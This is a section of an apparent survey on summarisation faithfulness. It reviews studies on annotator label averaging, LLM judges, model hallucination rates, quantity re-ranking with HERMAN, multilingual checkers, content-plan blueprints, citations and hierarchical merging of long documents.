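Many datasets give each summary a single label, faithful or unfaithful. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) asked in *Averaging Bias* whether annotators apply this rule. All three work at Stony Brook University, but Zhang previously worked at Edinburgh on the method with Xu and Perez-Beltrachini.

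Their example is a summary of three sentences with one error. In the ferry case it could be "A ferry ran aground near Oban. Lifeboats took off 60 people. The crew stayed aboard." If 1 means faithful and 0 means unfaithful, the sentences get 1, 0 and 1. The strict rule takes the minimum, 0. The mean is 0.67, and an annotator who thinks the summary is mostly right may well label it faithful.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the human labels more closely resemble the minimum or the mean of the sentence labels. The collections had no labels for single sentences, so the researchers generated them with five open-weight language models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. They then correlated the minimum and the mean with the human labels on four benchmarks. The mean correlated more strongly in 16 of the 20 comparisons and tied in one.

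Poor judges could make the mean look better than the minimum even if the annotators were strict. If a judge is wrong about 10% of sentences and its mistakes are independent, it will reject 27% of perfectly faithful three-sentence summaries under the minimum rule, since $1 - 0.9^3 = 0.27$, but the mean will change little. Zhang and colleagues derived how accurate the judges had to be to rule this out. The judges could be wrong about at most 17.5% of sentences on one benchmark and 32.2% on another, and on the other two they only had to do better than chance. All five judges met these requirements when an annotator checked 492 sentences, though the worst was wrong about 29% of the time on one benchmark.

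The correlations alone are only moderately convincing. None is above 0.47, and outside HaluEval, the largest benchmark, with 20,000 summaries, most of the gaps are smaller than the margins of error. Stronger evidence comes from summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five judges flagged a sentence. An annotator reviewed 78 such sentences and found 61 unfaithful. Some of the errors, especially in HaluEval, were leftover bits of web page, which a reader may have ignored without averaging anything.

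If labels do behave like averages, ranking automatic scores by their agreement with people favours scores that are also averages. SummaC's simpler version averages in this way, and it gives the paper's own example, in which the third sentence is unsupported, the same score of 0.67. A stricter checker could correctly identify more errors and still rank lower.

### Language models as judges

Models used in place of annotators make errors of their own, and their accuracy varies widely. On *FaithBench*, older detectors were right only about half the time, while *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports balanced accuracies from 60.8% for Llama 3.1 8B to 84.0% for OpenAI's o3-mini. Accuracy on ordinary summaries should be higher, because FaithBench deliberately consists of hard cases on which detectors had often disagreed.

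Model judges may also favour their own writing. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, five models rated summaries by people and by one another on a five-point scale. The other four models rated Claude Opus 4.6's summaries 0.49 points below the human ones for faithfulness. Including Claude's own ratings reduced the gap to 0.26. Excluding each model's ratings of its own summaries removes this bias, but not mistakes that all the judges share because of similar training. Shared mistakes also weaken any argument that five judges must be right because they agree.

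### Error rates of current models

The same study offers one of the better measurements of recent models. Zheng Zhao of Edinburgh and co-authors split each summary into claims and had GPT-5.4 check them against the source document alone, using FActScore and three similar methods. The table gives the average share of claims that the source supported.

| Source documents | Human summaries | Five models |
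|---|---|---|
| Chinese fiction | 0.84 | 0.77–0.79 |
| Research papers, for lay readers | 0.69 | 0.72–0.75 |
| Sets of news articles | 0.82 | 0.74–0.76 |
| Academic talks | 0.80 | 0.72–0.75 |
| EU legislation | 0.85 | 0.78–0.80 |

By this measure, between a fifth and just over a quarter of the claims made by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5 lacked support. People did better than the models on everything except research papers, where people often explained the science with background knowledge. The human score on the papers recovered once the checker could also search the web.

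The comparison between people and models is more trustworthy than the percentages. Human writers also appear to leave 15% to 31% of their claims unsupported, but some of those claims may have support that the checker missed in long and difficult documents. GPT-5.4 was both the checker and one of the models tested. The percentages also don't measure how many summaries contain an error. If a summary made ten claims, each with a 78% chance of being supported, and errors were independent, 92% of such summaries would contain at least one unsupported claim. Errors probably cluster, which would lower that share.

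In *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) count how many whole summaries contain unsupported content, but only for small open models. GPT-4o labelled 25% of Llama 3.1 8B's summaries of XSum articles as containing unsupported content, and 70% of those by Llama 3.2 1B. For CNN and Daily Mail articles, the figures were 17% and 64%. No person checked these labels, and they are weak evidence about much larger models.

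The rate also depends on what the document claims. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used 940 pairs of short documents that differed only in their central claim. One version agreed with what models had learned in training and the other conflicted with it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported the claim faithfully for 99% of the documents that agreed and 66.7% of those that conflicted. The documents were artificial, a model judged the summaries, and hedged summaries and refusals counted as failures. On health, science and social topics, Claude mostly failed by refusing, which a user can see at once. One version of the open model Tulu 3 reversed the document's claim without warning in 46.9% of such cases.

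## Correcting quantities and training across languages

A program that checks summaries can also help improve them. Edinburgh researchers have used such checkers to choose among the candidate summaries that a finished system produces, and to change what a system learns from its training data.

### Choosing the summary with the right numbers

*Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Zhao, Cohen and Webber, 2020) focuses on quantities, meaning dates, times, percentages, sums of money, measurements, ordinals and cardinal numbers. About 55% of XSum's reference summaries contain at least one. Readers may not notice a wrong number unless it is wildly wrong. Quantities are easier to check than references to people, because a text rarely refers back to a number with a word like "he" or "it". In one of the paper's examples, an article about an eruption of Mount Sinabung in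 Indonesia mentions that an eruption in 2014 killed more than a dozen people. A system's summary reported that the new eruption had killed at least 11.

Zhao and colleagues created summaries with wrong quantities to train a checker. They used a standard tagging program to find the quantities in each XSum article and its reference summary, written by a journalist. They labelled the reference summary "verified", then replaced its quantities with others of the same type from the article and labelled the result "unverified". For the ferry article, "Lifeboats took 48 people off a ferry" would be verified, and a copy with 12 or 60 in place of 48 would be unverified. They dropped any summary if the article had no suitable replacement, which left 190,370 training examples, half verified and half unverified.

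Their system, HERMAN, reads an article and a summary and makes two predictions. It labels each word of the summary as part of a verified quantity, part of an unverified quantity or neither, and it estimates the probability $p$ that the summary as a whole is verified. Training minimises a weighted sum of a local loss for the word labels and a global loss for the summary:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{local}} + (1-\alpha)\mathcal{L}_{\text{global}}.$$

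The local loss is the negative log-probability of the correct word labels. The global loss is $-\log p$ for a verified summary and $-\log(1-p)$ for an unverified one. Zhao and colleagues set $\alpha$, the weight on the local loss, to 0.66, so the local loss counted about twice as much as the global loss.

HERMAN scores the candidate summaries left at the end of a summariser's beam search and returns the highest-scoring one unchanged. The global version uses $p$ as the score. The local version averages the probabilities of the labels on quantity words, counting those of unverified words as negative. The table shows both scores for three candidate summaries of the ferry article, listed in the summariser's order of preference. The probabilities are invented.

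| Candidate | Labels on quantities | Local score | Global score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifeboats took 60 people off a ferry on Tuesday | 60: unverified, 0.70; Tuesday: verified, 0.90 | (−0.70 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Lifeboats took 48 people off a ferry on Tuesday | 48: verified, 0.80; Tuesday: verified, 0.90 | (0.80 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Lifeboats took passengers off a ferry on Tuesday | Tuesday: verified, 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

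Without HERMAN, the system would output the summary with 60. The global version corrects it to 48. The local version selects the last candidate because leaving out the number of people removes the less certain label from the average. That summary is faithful but less informative.

### What re-ranking achieved

Zhao and colleagues re-ranked the output of three summarisers: BART, TConvS2S and BertSum, which is built on BERT. The table shows ROUGE-1 scores for each system's original choice, for the global version of HERMAN and for a rule that always picks the shortest candidate. Precision is the share of the summary's words that occur in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's words that occur in the summary, and F1 combines the two.

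| Summariser | Choice | Precision | Recall | F1 | Quantities per summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | Original | 41.54 | 49.64 | 44.57 | 0.89 |
| BART | HERMAN | 43.52 | 47.88 | 44.79 | 0.92 |
| BART | Shortest | 46.95 | 45.50 | 45.40 | 0.69 |
| BertSum | Original | 40.73 | 38.37 | 38.86 | 0.65 |
| BertSum | HERMAN | 41.59 | 37.99 | 39.06 | 0.81 |
| BertSum | Shortest | 42.26 | 36.78 | 38.71 | 0.62 |
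| TConvS2S | Original | 34.63 | 30.42 | 31.80 | 0.58 |
| TConvS2S | HERMAN | 34.82 | 30.36 | 31.85 | 0.78 |
| TConvS2S | Shortest | 37.28 | 27.43 | 30.99 | 0.45 |

HERMAN raised precision and lowered recall for all three systems, and F1 rose by at most 0.22 points. These are small changes for a method that replaced most of the summaries (only 17% of BART's top-ranked summaries and 9% of TConvS2S's stayed first). For BART, choosing the shortest candidate gave a better F1 than HERMAN did. The local version lowered F1 for BertSum and TConvS2S. The quantity counts in the last column are more encouraging. The shortest candidates had fewer quantities than the originals, while HERMAN's summaries had more, so HERMAN was not gaining precision by avoiding numbers.

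ROUGE does not measure whether those numbers were right, so Zhao and colleagues also asked three volunteers to compare 37 pairs of summaries. Each pair contained the original summary and HERMAN's choice, which were nearly identical except for one quantity. All three volunteers agreed on which quantity was more faithful in 19 pairs, preferring HERMAN's summary in 12 and the original in 7. The majority votes in the other 18 pairs split evenly. By chance alone, HERMAN would win at least 12 of those 19 pairs about 18% of the time, so this is weak evidence, and the researchers call it preliminary.

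The volunteers' other answers show further limits of re-ranking. In 21 trials, at least two volunteers considered both summaries equally unfaithful. According to an article on the bookmaker Paddy Power Betfair, its shares had fallen by more than 5%. The original summary had 6% and HERMAN's had 7%, and re-ranking cannot produce the right figure when no candidate contains it. Another article was about a tax on insurance rising from 6% to 9.5%. All three volunteers preferred HERMAN's summary, in which premiums would rise "by 9.5%", to the original's "by 9%". The article does contain 9.5%, but as the new tax rate rather than the size of the increase, much as the ferry article contains 60 as the limit on the licence.

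### Labels that were often wrong

A more basic weakness of HERMAN's training data is that it labels every quantity in a journalist's summary as verified, even when the article doesn't support it. In the test set, fewer than 16% of reference summaries have quantity tokens that also appear in the article. If 55% of those summaries contain a quantity, as in XSum overall, then fewer than three in ten of the summaries with a quantity have such a match. Exact matching misses some supported quantities, such as a "three-car" crash that the article describes with "all three vehicles", but many of the "verified" labels must still be wrong. Zhao and colleagues knew this, and they showed their volunteers the reference summary along with the article, so a number that only the journalist supplied could pass as faithful in the human study too.

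By contrast, the swapped quantities all come from the article. A classifier could therefore do well on this data partly by treating numbers from the article as suspect, which is the reverse of what a checker should do. HERMAN told verified from unverified summaries with 80% accuracy, but this does not rule out the shortcut, because the researchers made the test examples in the same way. HERMAN must have learned more than this, since in one pair it replaced "more than 1,500" cuts in savings rates with "more than 1,000", the figure in the article. The swaps also include no numbers from outside the article, although added outside material was the most common fault in XSum summaries.

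Later researchers still create errors by altering numbers. *LongNovel* (2026), a benchmark of summaries of novels, prompts a language model to pick a sentence containing a number and change the number. Alfano, Al Marjani and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators*, found a better way to make training examples. They had a model rewrite the document so that it contradicted the original, then summarise the rewritten version faithfully. The resulting sentences read naturally but are unfaithful to the original. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on English examples of this kind gained 12.3 points of balanced accuracy, compared with 10.2 when the model inserted errors directly into summaries.

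Exact matching can also be too strict, because a good summary may round a number or add two together. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, propose a score that accepts values within 5% of the source, values that follow from it by arithmetic, and relative dates such as "last Tuesday". On the ferry article, these rules would accept 47 passengers in place of 48. They would also accept the 60 people, both as the licence figure and as the sum of 48 and 12. The score uses the words around a number only to choose between several possible matches, so, like HERMAN, it has difficulty detecting a correct number used in the wrong role.

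### Carrying English scores into other languages

Most checkers worked only in English when Qiu, Ziser and colleagues (2023) wrote *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multilingual Summarisation*. Four of the five authors were at Edinburgh. They could have translated every summary into English before checking it, but this is slow and adds translation errors each time. They translated the training data for a checker instead, and called the result mFACT. The procedure has four steps:

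1. Score XSum's training pairs with four English methods and average the results. One method checks grammatical relations between words, one asks questions, one counts names and other entities missing from the article, and one is the classifier of Cao and colleagues for false additions.
2. Keep the pairs with the highest averages as faithful examples and those with the lowest as hallucinated ones.
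3. Translate both sets into the target language with Google's translation service.
4. Train a multilingual version of BERT to tell them apart.

To check how often translation introduced errors, the researchers read 100 of the supposedly faithful Chinese examples. Thirteen were unfaithful, four because of translation and nine because the English scores had ranked them wrongly.

Across Chinese, French, Hindi, Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese, mFACT classified 95.3% of the translated test examples correctly, compared with 52.9% for a classifier trained on multilingual NLI data and 64.2% for one trained on the untranslated English examples. This test is easier than real use because it contains only the top and bottom of a ranking by the same four English scores. The advantage of translating almost disappeared when the classifiers were compared with human preferences, where the Pearson correlation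 was 0.45 for mFACT and 0.44 for the classifier trained on English. This is probably because the English-trained classifier was too strict, rejecting 72% of the faithful examples, and a classifier that is too strict can still rank summaries sensibly.

Alfano and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with larger models. Their judges improved by 7.8 points on average after training on English examples alone, compared with 6.2 points after training on mixtures of languages. Translating the test material into English usually lowered accuracy, except for Hindi, in which the models were weak.

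### Weighting the training examples

Qiu and colleagues wanted the checker mainly for languages with few reference summaries, where a system can learn to summarise in English and then apply the skill to the other language. They used an existing method, MAD-X, which adds small trainable modules called adapters to a multilingual model. One adapter learns the language from Wikipedia and another learns to summarise from English examples. Replacing the English language adapter with a Turkish one lets the system summarise Turkish articles without training on any Turkish summaries.

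Transfer of this kind can increase hallucination. To measure this effect, the researchers transferred in the other direction, into English, where they could use the four original scores. They trained models on 1,000 English examples, with or without earlier training on summaries in another language. When they trained the whole model, the earlier training raised ROUGE-1 from 24.0 to 32.1, but it also raised the share of names and other entities in the summaries that did not appear in the article, from 16.8% to 41.5%. When they trained only adapters, that share rose much less, from 33.3% to 35.1%.

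Their remedy was to let unfaithful references influence the model less. Ordinary training averages the gradients of the loss $J$ over a batch of $m$ examples and moves the parameters $\theta$ a small step, of size $\eta$, in the direction that lowers the loss. Qiu and colleagues multiply each gradient by the example's faithfulness score $z^{(i)}$, between 0 and 1:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} z^{(i)}\,\nabla_\theta J\big(x^{(i)}, y^{(i)}; \theta\big).$$

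A reference that scores 0.9 moves the model three times as far as one that scores 0.3, given the same gradient. The model can therefore still learn something about style from a journalist's sentence that contains an unsupported date. Aharoni, Narayan and colleagues (2022), in *Multilingual Summarization with Factual Consistency Evaluation*, had instead used a multilingual NLI model to remove bad examples or control generation. All six authors, including Lapata, gave Google affiliations.

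The table compares ordinary MAD-X with the weighted version. New word pairs are pairs of adjacent words that occur in the summary but not in the article.

| Language | mFACT: MAD-X | mFACT: weighted | ROUGE-1: MAD-X | ROUGE-1: weighted | New word pairs: MAD-X | New word pairs: weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 39.6 | 43.2 | 29.6 | 31.2 | 21.6% | 30.2% |
| Spanish | 21.9 | 23.8 | 23.4 | 24.3 | 22.0% | 34.5% |
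| Turkish | 33.2 | 34.9 | 17.2 | 17.2 | 38.7% | 45.3% |
| Vietnamese | 36.6 | 38.3 | 27.2 | 27.8 | 27.4% | 30.2% |
| Hindi | 28.4 | 28.5 | 25.5 | 24.5 | 25.6% | 34.9% |
| French | 38.7 | 36.8 | 26.0 | 27.7 | 18.9% | 33.8% |

Weighting improved mFACT in four languages, made no real difference in Hindi and lowered it in French. These results depend partly on when training stops. The table uses the version of each model with the best mFACT on validation data. When the researchers instead kept the version with the best ROUGE, weighting lowered mFACT in Hindi, Turkish and French.

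Human judges were more positive, preferring the weighted summaries for both faithfulness and informativeness in all six languages, including French. However, they read only nine documents per language, and their agreement was low (Fleiss's kappa of 0.28).

Some newer evidence suggests that the gap between languages persists, at least in smaller models. Ryu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization*, had open models summarise English news in 24 languages. A model judge rated the consistency of Qwen3.5-9B's summaries at 4.57 out of 5 in languages with plentiful data and 4.08 in those with little. For the 2-billion-parameter version, the ratings were 3.65 and 1.26. When one article mentioned a Scottish Cup semi-final, the German summary was correct, but the match became the final in the Hungarian summary and part of the "Champions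 Cup" in the Turkish one.

*Preserving What Matters* (2026) found that a commercial system for summarising the text in screenshots had nearly identical hallucination scores in ten languages. All were between 9.95 and 10.00, a range too narrow to show much difference. The scores fell much further when the system had to compress its material severely.

### When the document and summary are in different languages

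Training data can be even noisier for cross-lingual summarisation, where the summary is in a different language from the document. *Leveraging Entailment Judgements in Cross-Lingual Summarisation* (Zhang and Perez-Beltrachini, 2024), from Edinburgh, uses XWikis, which pairs the body of a Wikipedia article in one language with the opening paragraph of the article on the same subject in another. Different people may have written the two articles, so an English opening can easily contain facts that a French body lacks. Bilingual annotators judged 238 sentences from the English reference summaries and found that 37% to 48% were unsupported, depending on the document's language.

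Zhang and Perez-Beltrachini first checked whether an NLI model could work across languages. A model trained on English pairs was 87% accurate in English and 82% to 86% accurate when the premise and hypothesis were in different languages. They then compared several ways of choosing the premise, using AUC, the chance that a supported sentence scores higher than an unsupported one. Guessing would give 50%. Using the whole document gave 65%, the single best sentence gave 72%, and InFusE, their earlier method with Xu that builds up a small set of sentences, gave 78%.

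With InFusE's scores for the references, they trained the multilingual model mBART50 in four ways:

- Ordinary training on every reference.
- Filtering, which removes the document–summary pairs with the lowest scores.
- Masking, which keeps those pairs but ignores the loss on the words of low-scoring sentences.
- Unlikelihood training, which also penalises the model for giving those words a high probability.

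The penalty in unlikelihood training for a word $c$ from a low-scoring sentence is

$$-\alpha \log\big(1 - p(c)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ sets its strength. Leaving out $\alpha$, a word with a probability of 0.9 costs 2.3 and one with a probability of 0.1 costs only 0.1. During training the model also receives a signal for whether each word comes from a supported sentence. When it writes summaries of its own, the signal is always set to "supported".

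Two annotators for each language rated 20 summaries per method on a scale of 1 to 4. The table shows their average ratings for faithfulness and informativeness (how well the summary covers the main points of the reference), along with InFusE scores on the full test sets.

| Document language | Training | InFusE | Faithfulness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Ordinary | 38.1 | 2.13 | 2.03 |
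| French | Filtering | 46.7 | 2.28 | 2.00 |
| French | Masking | 47.5 | 2.98 | 2.33 |
| French | Unlikelihood | 47.5 | 3.10 | 2.38 |
| Chinese | Ordinary | 43.9 | 1.90 | 2.28 |
| Chinese | Filtering | 44.1 | 2.05 | 1.96 |
| Chinese | Masking | 47.9 | 2.60 | 2.18 |
| Chinese | Unlikelihood | 49.2 | 3.08 | 2.30 |

Filtering improved faithfulness least and made the Chinese summaries somewhat less informative. Masking did much better, and unlikelihood training raised faithfulness by about a point in both languages without making the summaries less informative. For German and Czech documents, there are only automatic scores. Masking had the best InFusE score in German (45.7, up from 41.7), and unlikelihood training had the best in Czech (41.3, up from 37.5). ROUGE-L changed by no more than 0.3 points in any of the four languages.

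InFusE is biased toward a favourable result here, because it was also used to decide which references to treat as unreliable. UniEval, a separate score that compares the summary with the English version of the article, rose by only 0.7 to 2.0 points with unlikelihood training. The human ratings are better evidence, but there were few of them, and the annotators' agreement on faithfulness was at most a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

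The methods also left most of the noise untreated. Zhang and Perez-Beltrachini treated only the lowest-scoring 10% of examples as unfaithful for French, German and Czech, and 20% for Chinese, far below the 37% to 48% that annotators found. They chose these thresholds to balance data quality against quantity. They also criticise using the scores directly as weights, as Qiu and colleagues did when training their summarisers. If no score exceeds 0.7, every example loses influence, but this would act much like a lower learning rate, which is easy to correct. Their more serious objection is that small errors in the scores directly affect training.

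### Changing outputs or changing training data

Re-ranking works with any summariser that produces several candidates, without retraining. But the checker has to run on every new document, and the summariser remains prone to the errors it learned from its references. *An Empirical Study of Many-to-Many Summarization with Large Language Models* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) suggests that even a capable model can learn such errors from references. The researchers tuned language models on 19,530 examples in six languages. ROUGE-1 for LLaMa-2-13B rose from 21.5 to 37.7. In a human check of 100 documents, however, the share of its summaries with unsupported events rose from 17% to 23%, and the share with wrong details from 13% to 18%. The share with wrong entities fell from 12% to 9%. The researchers suspect that the human-written references contained background information missing from the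 documents.

This is a good reason to repair the training data when retraining is possible. The two approaches can also be combined, since a summariser trained on better references should produce better candidates for the re-ranker.

Either approach can make a system more faithful by limiting what it writes. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a summary can avoid hallucination by keeping to general phrases. Their rule of choosing the shortest candidate had the highest precision for every summariser, but for BART it cut the number of quantities per summary by more than a fifth. In training, the equivalent risk is that the model copies more of the source. When Zhang and Perez-Beltrachini filtered English XWikis data, removing 40% of the training pairs instead of 10% raised InFusE from 47.7 to 55.4, but the share of new word pairs in the summaries fell from 49% to 43% and the copied passages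 became longer. Qiu and colleagues found a similar effect when they compared their weighting method with a rival. The rival method trains a second model on hallucinated examples and subtracts what it learned. Its average mFACT was slightly higher than that of weighting (34.4 against 34.3), but only 22% of its word pairs were new, compared with 35% for weighting.

New word pairs show that a model is not just copying, but a short, original summary can still omit useful information, such as the number of passengers. The human ratings of informativeness address this more directly, and they are the best reason to think that unlikelihood training did not make summaries more faithful just by leaving information out.

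*When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) describes a language model that became better at arithmetic after extra training with numbers but also produced more unsupported figures. A comparison model trained on the same amount of purely financial text did not get worse, so the amount of training did not cause the problem. The extra training taught the model how to write numbers but included no examples that taught it when to leave one out.

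## Content plans and citations

Re-ranking and better training data leave the summariser to go from document to summary in one step. A content plan adds a step in between. The system first writes a list of questions, sentences or events for the summary to cover, then writes the summary with that list in view. For the ferry article, the plan might be:

> How many people did the lifeboats take off? 48
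> Where did the ferry run aground? Near Oban

Each item in the plan is a small claim, so a person or a program can check it against the article and delete any unsupported claim before the model writes the summary. The plan also helps trace errors, since someone who finds the incorrect figure 60 in the summary can check whether the plan already contained it.

For a document $d$, a plan $b$ and a summary $s$, the probability splits into two parts:

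$$p(b, s \mid d) = p(b \mid d)\; p(s \mid b, d).$$

The model may wrongly put 60 in the plan, or it may write a correct plan and then depart from it, because it can usually still use the whole document. A plan should therefore help only if it is more reliable than an unplanned summary and the summary follows it.

### Question-and-answer blueprints

Narayan and colleagues use a list of question-answer pairs as the plan and call it a blueprint. All nine authors gave Google affiliations. Summarisation datasets don't include blueprints, so the researchers made them from the reference summaries:

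1. A program finds the names and noun phrases in the summary, and a trained model writes a question to fit each one as its answer.
2. A second model answers the questions. If its answer differs from the original one, the pair is dropped.
3. The program splits the summary into short propositions and keeps one question for each, preferring the one whose answer comes last, since sentences tend to end with new information.
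4. From the remaining pairs, it repeatedly picks the one that shares the most words with the part of the summary not yet covered.
5. It sorts the chosen pairs by where their answers occur in the summary.

A summary about the Shelby Mustang produced 18 pairs, of which four were kept. Step 2 removed a pair that gave 1970 as the last year Shelby American built the car, because the year in the summary is 1968.

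None of these steps uses the source document. If a reference summary contains a year that isn't in the article, as many in XSum do, the blueprint can contain it too, and the model then learns to plan unsupported details.

Narayan and colleagues trained three versions of LongT5, a 3-billion-parameter model for long inputs. The end-to-end version writes the whole blueprint of questions and answers, then the summary. For television episodes, the two together average 598 words, which exceeds the researchers' output limit of 512 tokens (words or parts of words). The multi-task version saves space by writing only the answers before the summary and producing the questions separately. The iterative version plans one sentence, writes it, and then plans the next.

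The table shows the percentage of summary sentences that an entailment classifier found to be supported by the source.

| Model | Web pages answering a query | Web pages on one topic | Television transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 82.5 | 56.1 | 8.4 |
| End-to-end | 83.6 | 60.6 | 8.5 |
| Multi-task | 83.4 | 52.1 | 9.6 |
| Iterative | 84.8 | 64.4 | 20.8 |

The iterative version did best on all three datasets and was the only one with a large gain on television transcripts, but its ROUGE scores were lower than those of the model without a plan. The very low percentages for television may be partly due to classifier errors, since characters often reveal the plot indirectly.

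Shorter sentences could also explain some of the gain. If each fact in a summary has an 80% chance of being supported, independently of the others, a sentence with three facts is fully supported 51% of the time and a sentence with one fact 80% of the time. Spreading the same facts over more sentences would therefore raise the score without correcting any of them. When Narayan and colleagues limited the iterative version to one question per sentence, its score on television transcripts rose from 20.8 to 24.8, and they suggest that simplicity alone might be enough to reduce hallucination.

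A deletion experiment gives better evidence for the plan itself. The researchers removed every item the source could not answer and had the model write from the rest. The share of supported sentences rose by 0.3 to 4.6 points across all three versions and all three datasets. *Text-Blueprint* (2023), a web application, shows users the blueprint behind a summary and lets them make such changes by hand.

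Narayan and colleagues also describe a blueprint as a comprehensive explanation of the model's output, arguing that an error in the plan leads to an error in the summary. Their examples of edited plans show that the summary can depend on the plan. But annotators found that summaries of television episodes left out 12% of the blueprint's question-answer pairs in the iterative version, 27% in the end-to-end version and 63% in the multi-task version. They also found information in the summaries that was not in the blueprints. Even when the model follows a plan exactly, the plan doesn't explain why the model chose those items.

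### Adding citations to the plan

*Learning to Plan and Generate Text with Citations* (Fierro, Amplayo and colleagues, 2024) combines question plans with numbered citations. A blueprint alone does not refer back to the document. Fierro, from the University of Copenhagen, was an intern at Google, and Narayan, Lapata and the other co-authors were at Google DeepMind.

The system reads a query and ten passages, writes a plan of unanswered questions, and then writes a summary that cites passages by number. In the abstractive version, the model composes the questions itself. In the extractive version, another model first writes five questions for each passage, and the summariser copies some of them into its plan, so the source passage for each planned question is known.

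The reference summaries had no citations for a model to learn from, so Fierro and colleagues added them with an entailment classifier. They used it to score each passage against each summary sentence, and cited the highest-scoring passage. They evaluated the systems with a classifier trained on the same NLI dataset, and asked people to check 50 summaries from each system.

| Plan | Cited sentences supported, by classifier | Cited sentences fully supported, by people |
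|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6% | 46.9% |
| Abstractive | 74.2% | 49.4% |
| Extractive | 74.4% | 58.3% |

Human judges were much stricter than the classifier, and only their ratings showed a large difference between the two kinds of plan. In those ratings, copying questions from the passages helped considerably, but having the model write its own questions barely helped. The models may have learned to cite in a way that suits the classifier, since a classifier of the same kind chose their training citations.

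The citations were also accurate on question sets that the system had not trained on. People judged 88.1% of the abstractive version's cited sentences fully supported, compared with 76.5% for ChatGPT as of early 2023. However, its answers were less correct, with an average score of 17.3 against ChatGPT's 24.4.

### Support is different from use

A citation can be correct even if the cited passage had no influence on the sentence. If a model memorized the 48 from another report of the accident but cites the sentence about the lifeboats, a reader can still verify the number, but the citation doesn't show an engineer where the model got it.

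Fierro and colleagues trained their models on citations that show only that a passage supports a sentence. The classifier found a passage that entailed a sentence from Wikipedia, regardless of what the Wikipedia author had read. One of their experiments suggests how far the passages that support a sentence can differ from those the model used to write it. For the extractive version, they tried replacing the model's written citations with the passage each sentence's planned question came from. These citations are closer to a record of what the model did, but the share of supported sentences fell from 74.4% to 63.8%. The record is still incomplete, because the model can draw on all ten passages as it writes.

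The opposite case, evidence that the system used but that doesn't support the output, occurs in Hosking, Tang and Lapata (2023), in *Attributable and Scalable Opinion Summarization*. The three Edinburgh researchers wanted to summarise hundreds of reviews of a hotel or product and show which reviews lay behind each sentence. Their system, HERCULES, encodes every review sentence as a path of 12 codes, each with 12 possible values. Early codes capture the general topic and later ones the details. Each code $q_d$ has a vector $C_d(q_d)$, and the sum of these vectors,

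$$z = \sum_{d=1}^{D} C_d(q_d),$$

is all that the decoder receives when it turns a path back into a sentence. Stopping after a few codes should give a more general sentence.

To write a summary, HERCULES counts how many review sentences share each path or beginning of a path. It selects some paths that are frequent overall and others that are unusually frequent for this hotel or product, then decodes each into a sentence. The review sentences on a selected path are the evidence for that sentence. For example, the evidence for "Breakfast was good" includes a review that calls the buffet "varied and satisfying".

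These review sentences contributed to the output, because without them the path would have been less frequent and might not have been selected. But in a human check of 150 output sentences, most of the evidence supported the output sentence in only 65% of cases for hotels and 57.3% for products. The encoder handles negation poorly and gave the same path to a sentence calling a buffet "very good" and one calling it "not very good either". Since the decoder doesn't see the reviews, it can also write about speakers when the product is a pair of headphones. When one guest called the free breakfast the best of the trip, decoding only the first two codes of that sentence gave "The continental breakfast was a joke", and the praise returned only with the third code.

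HERCULES scored 92.0 on hotel reviews under SummaC, the sentence-by-sentence entailment score. The human reference summaries scored 58.9, and InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that could take in only 16 of the 100 reviews, scored 49.7. HERCULES's high score is limited evidence of faithfulness, because a short, general sentence is easy to support from a hundred reviews. Somebody will almost certainly have written that the breakfast was good, whether or not most guests agreed.

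### Merging summaries of long documents

Tracing a statement is harder when the document is too long for the model to read at once. A common solution is hierarchical merging, in which the system summarises the document in chunks, then repeatedly joins and summarises neighbouring summaries until one remains. After the first round, the model works only from its own summaries. If one of them gives the number of people as 60 instead of 48, no later stage can reveal the error, and each merge may introduce new ones.

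Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, both at Edinburgh, bring passages from the source into the later rounds. They choose the passages in three ways:

- Extract uses a trained extractive summariser to pick important sentences.
- Retrieve uses each summary as a search query to find matching passages in the text it covers.
- Cite has the model cite passages as it summarises and keeps those cited most often.

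The passages can replace the intermediate summaries or accompany them. Ou and Lapata tested every combination on 151 collections of US court documents and 194 books, with two Llama 3.1 models. The table gives results for the 70-billion-parameter model on books. PRISMA breaks the generated summary and an expert's reference summary into facts and measures how well the two sets match.

| Material for later rounds | SummaC | PRISMA |
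|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 39.1 | 42.2 |
| Summaries and extracted sentences | 37.6 | 45.6 |
| Extracted sentences only | 41.6 | 23.5 |
| Summaries and retrieved passages | 38.7 | 44.3 |
| Retrieved passages only | 44.4 | 25.4 |
| Summaries and cited passages | 37.8 | 40.8 |
| Cited passages only | 43.6 | 21.8 |

The two scores give nearly opposite rankings. SummaC was highest and PRISMA was lowest when the model worked from passages alone. Inspection showed that these summaries focused on minor details, such as casual dialogue and scene descriptions. A sentence about a minor conversation can be easy to verify because it closely matches the book's wording, yet convey little of the plot.

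Ou and Lapata also checked the summaries of one novel claim by claim. When the method used both summaries and extracted sentences, 72.7% of the claims were correct, compared with 59.1% for summaries only and 48.8% for extracted sentences only. The three methods rank in the same order on PRISMA, but the sample is tiny. If the first two summaries had 22 claims each, which would fit the percentages, they differ by three correct claims. The summary from extracted sentences alone was the least faithful of those checked, even though that method had a higher SummaC score than ordinary merging.

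### Highlights as a plan

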